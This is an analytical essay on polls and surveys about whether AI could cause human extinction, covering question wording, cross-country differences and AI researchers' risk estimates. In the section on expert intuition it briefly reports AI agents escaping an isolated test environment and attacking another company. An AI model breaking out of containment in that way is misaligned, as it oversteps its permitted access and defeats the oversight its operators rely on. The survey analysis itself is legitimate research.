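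YouGov randomised the wording of the pause question in the follow-up poll. A plain question about a six-month pause drew 57% support. Support was 61% when the question cited the technology leaders who had called for a pause and the risks they feared, and 60% when it also gave their critics' arguments. With only about a third of the 1,000 respondents in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size or hide a real effect of several points. The version that drew 61% had drawn 69% in the larger poll earlier in the month, a bigger gap than any between the wordings in the follow-up. YouGov points out that the larger poll took place shortly after the open letter that called for the pause. The experiment also measured support for a policy, which people could favour because they feared for their jobs.

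### What changed when Rethink Priorities asked differently

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults in the same month and weighted the results to match the population. Its researchers thought "concerned" was ambiguous, because people might use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. So they asked separately about likelihood and everyday worry.

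In one survey, an estimated 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had earlier asked without setting a deadline and found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years could consistently answer no to the first two questions and yes to YouGov's, but "moderately likely" may also sound stronger than "somewhat likely". In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than one in ten worried a lot. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

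The researchers also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. Someone embarrassed to admit a belief may still report honestly that others hold it. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who gave that answer for themselves. A few people may have hidden their fears, but respondents may equally have overestimated how many others held the belief.

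The largest disagreement with earlier polls was over whether AI would do more good or harm. Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% fell in between. Two or three months earlier, a Monmouth University poll had found 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm, and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities' researchers were not sure why the results differed so much, but they suggested that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may have led people to imagine a hostile machine.

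All these figures are more than three years old, and concern about AI has fallen and risen since then. They are still useful for comparing question wordings, because the polls were taken close together.

### Describing AI as a thinker or as a tool

If a phrase like "think for themselves" can make AI seem dangerous, the intuition that it is dangerous might depend on little more than word choice. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using data collected between January and May 2026. Their final sample was 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

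Two groups read neutral articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two read neutral articles about the recommendation systems that choose what people see online. For each topic, one group's version described AI as thinking, deciding and acting, while the other's gave the same facts but described AI as something people use. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

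Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the language changed people's views with how likely they are if it didn't. For both kinds of system combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including the one about humans losing control of AI. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive. So the choice of words probably doesn't create the danger intuition in half an hour, though years of reading about machines that think might still encourage it.

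A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence that views changed but doesn't measure how much. They also seemed less confident that safety testing works, with a Bayes factor of 37. That result is less secure, because everyone answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have prompted more doubt. For this group too, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, although that subject was the closest to the danger intuition.

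### Before and after an evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked directly about extinction in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

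Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean answer, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change their answer.

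| How much people had heard about the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts human extinction, so their answers say little about the general public. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker, although the answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. But these limitations applied to newcomers and experts alike, so they don't easily explain why the newcomers' answers changed so much more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been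 better able to appreciate the counterarguments, though only two of the ten experts changed their answers at all.

The newcomers may have changed their minds because they learned something, so the change doesn't show that they had no opinion before. They also became more confident than anyone else, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. A researcher could test whether they had learned something or just adopted the latest view they heard by asking them again a few months later, or by sending half of them to an equally good talk by LeCun. If both audiences left agreeing with their speaker, neither group's answers would be much evidence of how dangerous AI is.

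### What a poll would need to measure a real intuition

A poll on the two intuitions should let people say that they have no opinion, with an option such as "I have no view either way". Bishop's option, "haven't thought much about this issue", would be a poor choice because people can have an intuition without much thought. It would exclude those who find it obvious that cleverer beings are dangerous but have never considered the matter further.

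Each question should also offer both answers instead of asking whether people agree with one. A pollster might ask whether machines much smarter than people would be dangerous or would be no more dangerous than other machines. Another question could ask whether a computer program could ever wipe out humanity by itself, or only if people used it to. The danger intuition and the tool intuition need separate questions because a person can hold both. Random halves of the sample should see the answers in opposite orders, in case people favour whichever comes first.

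Pollsters would then need to interview the same people again, preferably more than once and a few months apart, so that few of them remember their earlier answers. Someone who hasn't thought about AI between interviews but gives the same answer each time probably has an intuition, while someone who keeps switching has mixed feelings or none. Even with three interviews, some guessers would look consistent, because a person who picks one of two answers at random has a one in four chance of giving the same answer every time. If 40% of the sample were guessing, about 10% of the sample would look consistent by chance.

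Finally, researchers should ask the same people questions in the same form about other threats, including some that almost nobody has reason to fear, such as alien invasion. People who consistently call both AI and alien invasion dangerous are probably reporting a general unease, while those who consistently worry about AI but dismiss alien invasion are responding to AI in particular.

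## Cross-national surveys: whether the intuitions vary by country and culture

Almost all the polls and experiments described so far asked Americans. If either intuition is a Moorean fact, nearly everyone should accept it whatever their culture, so American opinion alone can't settle the matter. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review that mostly covers North America and Europe, warns that attitudes can vary a good deal between cultures and that its findings may not hold elsewhere.

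Pollsters have seldom asked people outside the West about extinction. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 questions from 50 countries, groups similar questions together, and of its two groups on extinction, one covers a single country and the other covers two. Pollsters in Asia, Africa and Latin America mostly ask how people feel about AI or how governments should regulate it, and the answers are only indirect evidence about the two intuitions.

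### Six Western countries in the same week

The US poll that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 was part of a survey that also covered Canada, the UK, France, Germany and Spain. More than 2,000 people answered in each country. According to the Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% thought the risk very low or nonexistent. On average, 12% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

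The share who saw at least a moderate risk came close to two thirds in the US, Canada, the UK and France, according to the Romanian site Digi24, which carried Politico's article. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that the share was clearly lower in Germany and Spain. In France, according to Clubic, 26.6% considered the risk moderate, 23.5% considered it significant, and 12.2% considered destruction almost certain. Only 6.3% ruled out any danger. More people than that may hold the tool intuition, since someone can see AI as a tool and still fear its misuse.

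All six countries are Western, and Public First polled them in the same week, while Anthropic's warnings were in the news. Many people evidently found such warnings credible. In France, 49.2% thought that AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe in the danger, and 25.4% thought the warnings were marketing. Digi24 reports that people in the other five countries also tended to think the warnings sincere. But someone who fears AI because they trust the people who build it is relying on testimony, which may be a good reason for fear but isn't an intuition. If people in all six countries trust the same few sources, their answers are not six independent pieces of support.

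However, the warnings of September 2026 can't explain all the worry, because YouGov had already found in December 2025 that 75% of people in the UK were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. As with Quinnipiac's similar question in the US, people could agree without thinking the threat likely. The warnings do seem to have changed some people's behaviour. In an Opinium poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings.

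Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, sees the six-country results as a typical technology panic, in which people have suffered little harm but heard many frightening stories. He expects the fear to fade as people gain experience of AI. In every country except Spain, at least a third of adults rarely or never used it. Spain's lower level of fear fits his explanation, but Germany's doesn't. Young French adults don't fit it well either. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3% wanted to pause its development, the highest share of any age group. They could have wanted a pause for reasons other than extinction, such as jobs.

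### Russia and the reversed age pattern

The six countries are more like one another in their politics and media than they are like Russia. On 3–6 November 2026 the polling firm Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online about the fear that AI could escape human control. Komsomolskaya Pravda, a Russian newspaper, reports that 18% thought such fears definitely justified and 41% probably justified. The newspaper describes the total as over 60%, but its figures add up to 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated, and 10% could not say.

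The question offered both answers, which limits the effect of acquiescence. But it was about losing control, which people can think possible without expecting extinction. They can also call a fear justified without being afraid themselves. Mosregtoday's *Восстание машин, потеря работы и деградация* reports that 49% of economically active Russians did not fear AI in a survey by the recruitment service SuperJob, and 38% found the question hard to answer. That leaves about 13% who were afraid, although the article's headline puts the figure at 49%.

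Other Russian surveys produced figures between these extremes. 360.ru's *Россияне оценили вероятность восстания машин из-за развития ИИ* describes a 2025 poll in which more than 32% thought there was a threat of a machine uprising. In December 2025, the Institute of Modern Media and the television channel Nauka asked 1,600 people which scientific advances alarmed them, without offering a list. Rambler's *Тревожность вокруг искусственного интеллекта резко выросла в России* reports that 27% named something to do with AI, up 12 percentage points from a year earlier, and 49% said nothing alarmed them. The 27% includes people worried about jobs as well as those worried about robots enslaving humanity. Since they thought of AI without prompting, they were probably not making up an opinion on the spot. Russian worry about AI had also grown well before the warnings of September 2026.

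Older Russians were more likely than younger ones to say the fear of losing control was justified. The share rose from 49% at ages 18 to 29 to 55% at 30 to 44, 62% at 45 to 59, and 68% at 60 and over. The youngest group was also more likely than the oldest to call the fear exaggerated (41% compared with 24%), so the age gap was not simply due to younger people being less willing to answer. SuperJob found a similar pattern, with 55% of people under 35 unafraid of AI, compared with 39% of those over 45.

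In the United States, by contrast, YouGov found in April 2023 that younger adults were more worried than older adults about AI ending humanity. Whether AI is dangerous can't depend on where someone lives, so if the age patterns really differ between countries, something about the people must explain the difference.

But the difference may come from the questions. Young Americans also worried more about extinction in general. 30% of them thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. Russian Field didn't mention the end of humanity. Perhaps young people in both countries worry more about extinction, while older people worry more about unfamiliar technology getting out of hand. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both questions in both countries.

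### Feelings about AI in Asia, Africa and Latin America

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited, IT-Online reports. About half were more concerned than excited in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

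The interview method doesn't explain these differences. The Pew Research Center telephoned people in Italy and South Korea but interviewed people in Brazil and India face to face, and each method produced both high and low levels of concern. Awareness of AI also varied widely. In Japan, 53% had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 12% in Kenya. Many Kenyans would therefore be answering a question about extinction after hearing little about AI, which makes nonattitudes (answers with no real opinion behind them) more likely.

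The market research company Ipsos found much more excitement than Pew did in some of the same countries, partly because respondents could say that AI made them both excited and nervous. In its 32-country survey, 83% of respondents in China, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea said AI made them excited (Ipsos, 2026). Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, and even among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, only 39% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2025). The table shows countries for which both Ipsos figures are available. The Japanese figures come from *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (PR Times, 2026).

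| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | +18 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |

Indians were twice as likely as Japanese people to be nervous, but also much more likely to be excited. At least 42% of Indians must have reported both feelings, and at least 22% of Japanese people must have reported neither. Some of this difference may come from how people in each country tend to answer surveys. Stanford HAI's annual AI report (2026) compares agreement with eight statements about AI across more than 30 countries, and Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement on all eight.

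Subtracting one figure from the other gives a fairer comparison. Suppose a share *a* of a country's people agree with any statement, while the rest answer sincerely, with a share *E* of them excited and *N* nervous. Ipsos would then report

excited = a + (1 − a)E and nervous = a + (1 − a)N,

so the difference is (1 − a)(E − N). If 30% of Indians agreed with everything, the reported 79% and 63% would correspond to 70% and 47% among the sincere. Acquiescence therefore shrinks the difference but can't reverse it, and the same is true if some people refuse to agree with anything. By this measure, Japan looks much like India and Thailand. Australia and New Zealand still look very different from all three.

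*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) avoided the problem with a December 2025 experiment that made people choose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. The 14,239 participants were in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The plans varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first.

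The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance. Yet China had some of the highest support for regulating AI in general, so people who want rules do not always put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly. But the plans concerned the workplace, policing and war, so someone could prefer safety because they feared unfair dismissal or wrongful arrest.

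Some worry about AI extends well beyond the West. In June 2026 Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil and Mexico, about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, which placed it ahead of immigration and energy security (GZERO Media, 2026). That figure is an average across all the countries, and individual countries could differ widely.

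### Rival explanations for the differences

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care less about safety because they want the economic growth that technology can bring. Ipsos likewise notes that it is tempting to see a divide between enthusiastic emerging economies in Asia and Latin America and nervous established ones in Europe and North America. But South Korea, a rich country, had the least concern in Pew's survey, and Brazil had about as much as Australia despite being much poorer. The desire for growth may also affect how much danger people accept without affecting how much they see. Someone who badly needs work may take a job in an unsafe mine without thinking the mine is safe. According to Ipsos, the countries most worried about environmental collapse, such as Indonesia and South Africa, are more willing than others to think AI's progress outweighs its harms,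 so their enthusiasm for AI doesn't come from a general lack of worry about disasters.

Trust in government might make people less afraid of AI, because they expect the authorities to stop anything dangerous. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were no more or less likely to support regulating AI. This is some evidence that trust matters little, but they compared people within the same country and measured support for regulation rather than fear. Differences in trust between countries could still affect how much people fear AI.

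Media coverage is another possible cause, since people who share a language can share films, newspapers and social media. In a YouGov survey of nine Western countries, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the US were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Social Europe describes a similar divide in another survey, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. However, language doesn't explain why the French were as likely as the British in September 2026 to see AI as a risk to humanity, or why Italians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey.

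Changes within one country give better evidence about the media's influence, because language and culture stay much the same. In 2016, only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI when asked to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden ten-point rise after public warnings from leading AI researchers. But ChatGPT had also become popular by then, so people could have been reacting to what they saw AI do as well as to the headlines.

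Translation may account for some of the smaller differences. PR Times' English account of the Japanese results uses "anxious" where Ipsos uses "nervous", and a person can be nervous about a new gadget without being anxious about it. Words for degrees of risk are just as hard to match. If the German word for a "moderate" risk sounds a little stronger than the English one, fewer Germans will choose it, even if they hold the same opinion. Pollsters can check for this by having other translators translate the questions back, but even a faithful translation may carry different associations.

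Psychologists have also looked for cultural causes. One idea is that people are more comfortable with intelligent machines if their religious traditions hold that objects can have spirits, as Shinto does in Japan. They might find the tool intuition less natural, since a machine with a mind would seem less strange to them. They might also find such a machine less threatening, because they wouldn't assume that a mind unlike ours is an enemy.

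Japan's low nervousness seems to give this idea only weak support, because its excitement was also low and the gap between the two was no greater than in India or Thailand. A defender could answer that those countries have related traditions, such as the yearly festival at which many Hindus honour their tools and machines. But if related traditions count, the idea is hard to test by comparing countries. Researchers could learn more by comparing people within one country who do and don't believe that objects can have spirits.

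People may also differ in whether they want AI to have influence of its own. Someone who values control over their surroundings may want a machine that only carries out orders, while someone who sees themselves as part of a larger whole may be happy for a machine to influence them as a friend or teacher does. If so, the same system could strike one person as a threat and the other as a companion, even though both expected it to do the same things. That difference would come from what they want from AI, so it wouldn't show which of them had judged the danger correctly.

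Slow-changing traditions can't fully explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries, because those attitudes can shift quickly. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed, and Indian culture can't have changed much in a year.

### What agreement or disagreement between cultures would prove

People can agree that something is dangerous and worry about it to different degrees, so differences in nervousness don't refute the danger intuition. People in Dublin think about cobras less often than people in rural India, but they still think cobras are dangerous. Similarly, an Indian who is excited about AI products may accept that machines much smarter than people would be dangerous. To count strongly against the danger intuition, a survey would have to find a culture in which most people understand that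 claim and reject it. A culture in which most people thought a tool could wipe out humanity by itself would count against the tool intuition in the same way. None of these surveys asked about either claim directly.

Disagreement within countries, which is not limited to the US, also counts against treating either view as a Moorean fact. In each of the six Western countries, more than a fifth of people saw little or no risk to humanity, while a majority saw at least a moderate risk. Russians were divided too.

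Both intuitions appear in Russia in familiar forms. In Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Иван Иваныч человечество не убьет*, the cybersecurity expert Andrei Masalovich compares AI to a brick thrown from a window, where the thrower is to blame. Later in the interview he compares a powerful AI to a person who opens their eyes to find an ape beside them, claiming to be their creator and expecting them to obey. The first comparison resembles Andreessen's toaster and the second Russell's gorillas. Alexander Kugaevskikh of ITMO University in St Petersburg also expresses the tool intuition in Radio 1's *Ученый объяснил, почему человечество не потеряет контроль над ИИ*, saying that AI is an instrument that has no self-awareness and cannot set its own goals.

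These similarities are less impressive because the Russians did not arrive at their views independently. Masalovich was answering questions about researchers who had resigned from Anthropic, and Kugaevskikh was responding to developers' calls for a pause. Russians have been following much the same debate as Americans, and people in many countries have seen the *Terminator* films. If people everywhere feared clever machines because of the same few films and news stories, their agreement would add little to the evidence in those stories.

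Agreement that comes from a shared source can still be good evidence if the source is direct experience of the facts. People everywhere believe that dropped stones fall because they have all seen stones fall. People in every country also use tools and meet others stronger than themselves, but that experience can't settle whether a machine smarter than people would be more like a tool or more like a stronger person.

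Researchers could look for more independent agreement among people who have heard little about the debate. In the median country in Pew's survey, 14% had heard nothing at all about AI. An interviewer could ask whether it would be dangerous to make something much better than any person at planning and persuading, without calling it a machine or a being. Another group could hear the same question, but with the thing described as built to serve people. If people in very different cultures gave the same answer to both versions, their agreement would be hard to attribute to Hollywood or the news from Anthropic.

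## Surveys of researchers, engineers and users: whether working with AI improves the intuition

People who have heard little about AI can give independent opinions, but they don't know how it behaves. People who build it or use it every day know much more, but the two sides of the debate disagree about how this experience affects their intuitions. Those who dismiss the danger say that engineers watch their systems fail all day and so know that the fear of extinction is a fantasy. Those who take it seriously say that engineers are so used to the limits of present systems that they can't imagine later ones, and that their salaries and pride in their work discourage them from trying.

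Both accounts imply that people who work with AI will be less worried about it than everyone else. They differ on whether this is because those people know more or because they fail to see the danger. A survey that found engineers unworried would therefore not show which account is right, and one that found many engineers worried would be some evidence against both.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

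In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert needs a regular environment, in which past cases are a good guide to new ones, and rapid feedback, which exposes mistakes soon enough to learn from them. A baker, who can often tell from the feel of the dough how a loaf will turn out, has both. The same flour and oven give much the same bread every morning, and the baker sees the result within hours.

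An engineer who predicts how a model will behave next week meets both conditions fairly well. A model that muddles dates on Monday will probably muddle them on Friday, and the engineer can check in minutes. Feedback is poorer for rare behaviour, because an engineer may run a system thousands of times without seeing it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The people who set up the test presumably expected the isolation to hold.

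A forecast of human extinction meets neither condition. Future systems may differ from present ones in the ways that matter most, so experience with a chatbot may be a poor guide to them. People also can't learn from the result, because nobody will be left if the forecast comes true, and if it hasn't come true yet, it still might. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Experts know the systems well but have no track record on that question, so it is hard to know how much to trust their probabilities.

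Forecasts for the next year or two fall in between. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. It asked them to forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

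The groups differed much more about when AI would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Forecasters will find out how they did on both questions. Some already have results from earlier questions, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines. After enough rounds, such scores could show whose judgment about AI progress to trust. They would help in assessing the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, but much less in assessing the premise that such AI would destroy humanity.

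### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals about the future of the field four times since 2016. It collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table takes its sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date is the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

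| Year of survey | Researchers | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome | Date for machines better at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016 AI Impacts asked about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave human extinction as an example. The later figures come from a more precise question about how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. AI Impacts also asked versions that set a 100-year limit or specified loss of control as the cause, and each researcher answered one version.

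The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% (reported by Kestin and Soares) to 18.3%, so the doubling exaggerates the change. Grace (2022) had already noted that the median researcher was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion was enough to cross it. The two surveys also had different participants, and the second may have drawn a slightly more worried group.

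Researchers disagree widely. According to Portfolio, 51% of those who answered any of the three versions in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from machines of this kind were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that people who build AI know the fear is a fantasy. If a typical pharmacist thought a new drug had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, nobody would say pharmacists had dismissed the risk. The figures are equally hard to reconcile with the claim that working in the field blinds people to the danger, unless the same people would have been even more worried in another job. AI Impacts surveyed only researchers, so we can't tell from its results whether they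 would have been.

The figures also cover more than extinction, since someone who expects AI to leave humanity alive but permanently powerless should count that outcome too. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Grace says that some researchers mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and that their probability for literal extinction may be low. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone and arrived at a chance of about 3% that AI would cause it this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The tournament had a deadline and a narrower outcome, so the lower number doesn't show that its participants were more optimistic than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

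### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers for its 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. In 2023 the rate was 15%. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the results exaggerate how many there are. In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers how large the effect could be. He supposes that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are three times as likely as others to reply. If p is their true share of the field, their share of the replies is

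3p / (3p + (1 − p)).

About 40% of replies in 2023 were in this group, which would make p about 18%. Christiano rounds this to 20% and says it would be a significant revision. The same assumption would reduce the 2024 figure from 51% to about 26%, which would still be a quarter of the field.

AI Impacts doubts that the bias is this strong. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question stayed to the end. Even if those who left were all among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. Some groups were less likely to reply, but correcting for this would not clearly make the field look less worried. For instance, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of disaster.

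At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part after seeing the questions. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought many of them adopted an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some questions asked researchers to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. This is a reasonable way to find out what people think would happen next, but the answers don't show how likely such machines are.

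AI Impacts' best reply to the charge of bias is that researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans also had a median of 5%. They are very unlikely to have taken part because they were campaigning about extinction. But some of them had picked the option "I can't remember thinking about this", so their 5% may be a nonattitude. An engineer who has never considered a question has no expertise on it, even if the question is about machines.

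The survey also missed many of the people who know the most advanced systems best. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

### How the wording changed the answers

In 2022 respondents gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% to the same outcome through loss of control. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Grace calls the result weird and suggests that it may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions and the median was near the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

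Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of AI's progress. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but a 56-year gap is hard to explain, since jobs consist of tasks. Such sensitivity to wording suggests that the researchers don't have much intuition for how quickly AI will progress.

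AI Impacts also discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks extinction almost impossible would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. It adds that, as far as it knows, nobody has repeated the experiment, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 20 million. But people whose answers can move that far after they read about lightning do not have a settled probability, and the examples could have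 lowered the answers just as easily as asking for percentages could have raised them.

Extinction seems less prominent when researchers are asked a more open question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its title from this result, but the title overstates it, because someone can think disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else, as most of the American voters who expect extinction seem to do. The survey's response rate was also only 4%.

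In an AI Impacts survey about possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. So nearly half take seriously one of the main ways AI could cause extinction, though extinction is not what most researchers worry about first.

### Samples that attract the worried

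Other surveys are more likely to recruit people who worry about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds, with time between rounds to consider each other's reasons. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. People who agree to rate AI risks three times probably already take them seriously. "Catastrophe" could also mean $100 billion in losses, even if nearly everyone survived.

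The non-profit group Palisade Research interviewed people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found people through its own contacts, and many of them work on safety. Palisade acknowledges that its sample was not representative. The interviewees' reasons are worth hearing, but the number of them who are worried is almost no evidence of how many people at the companies are.

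The same caution applies to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports him as saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works to keep AI systems in line with human values, agreed and put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Both know their colleagues better than a pollster does. But people tend to discuss such fears with colleagues who share them, so Coxon may overestimate how common they are.

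That same autumn, Cybernews ran a small survey of AI researchers of all kinds. Of the 103 who answered, 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8% ruled it out. Yet 49% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. AI Impacts had found a similar mix of hope and fear. Cybernews collected its answers while Coxon's warning was still in the news, so the risk figures may be higher than they would have been a year earlier.

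### People who use AI or have worked in technology

In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the frequent users were not simply more anxious in general.

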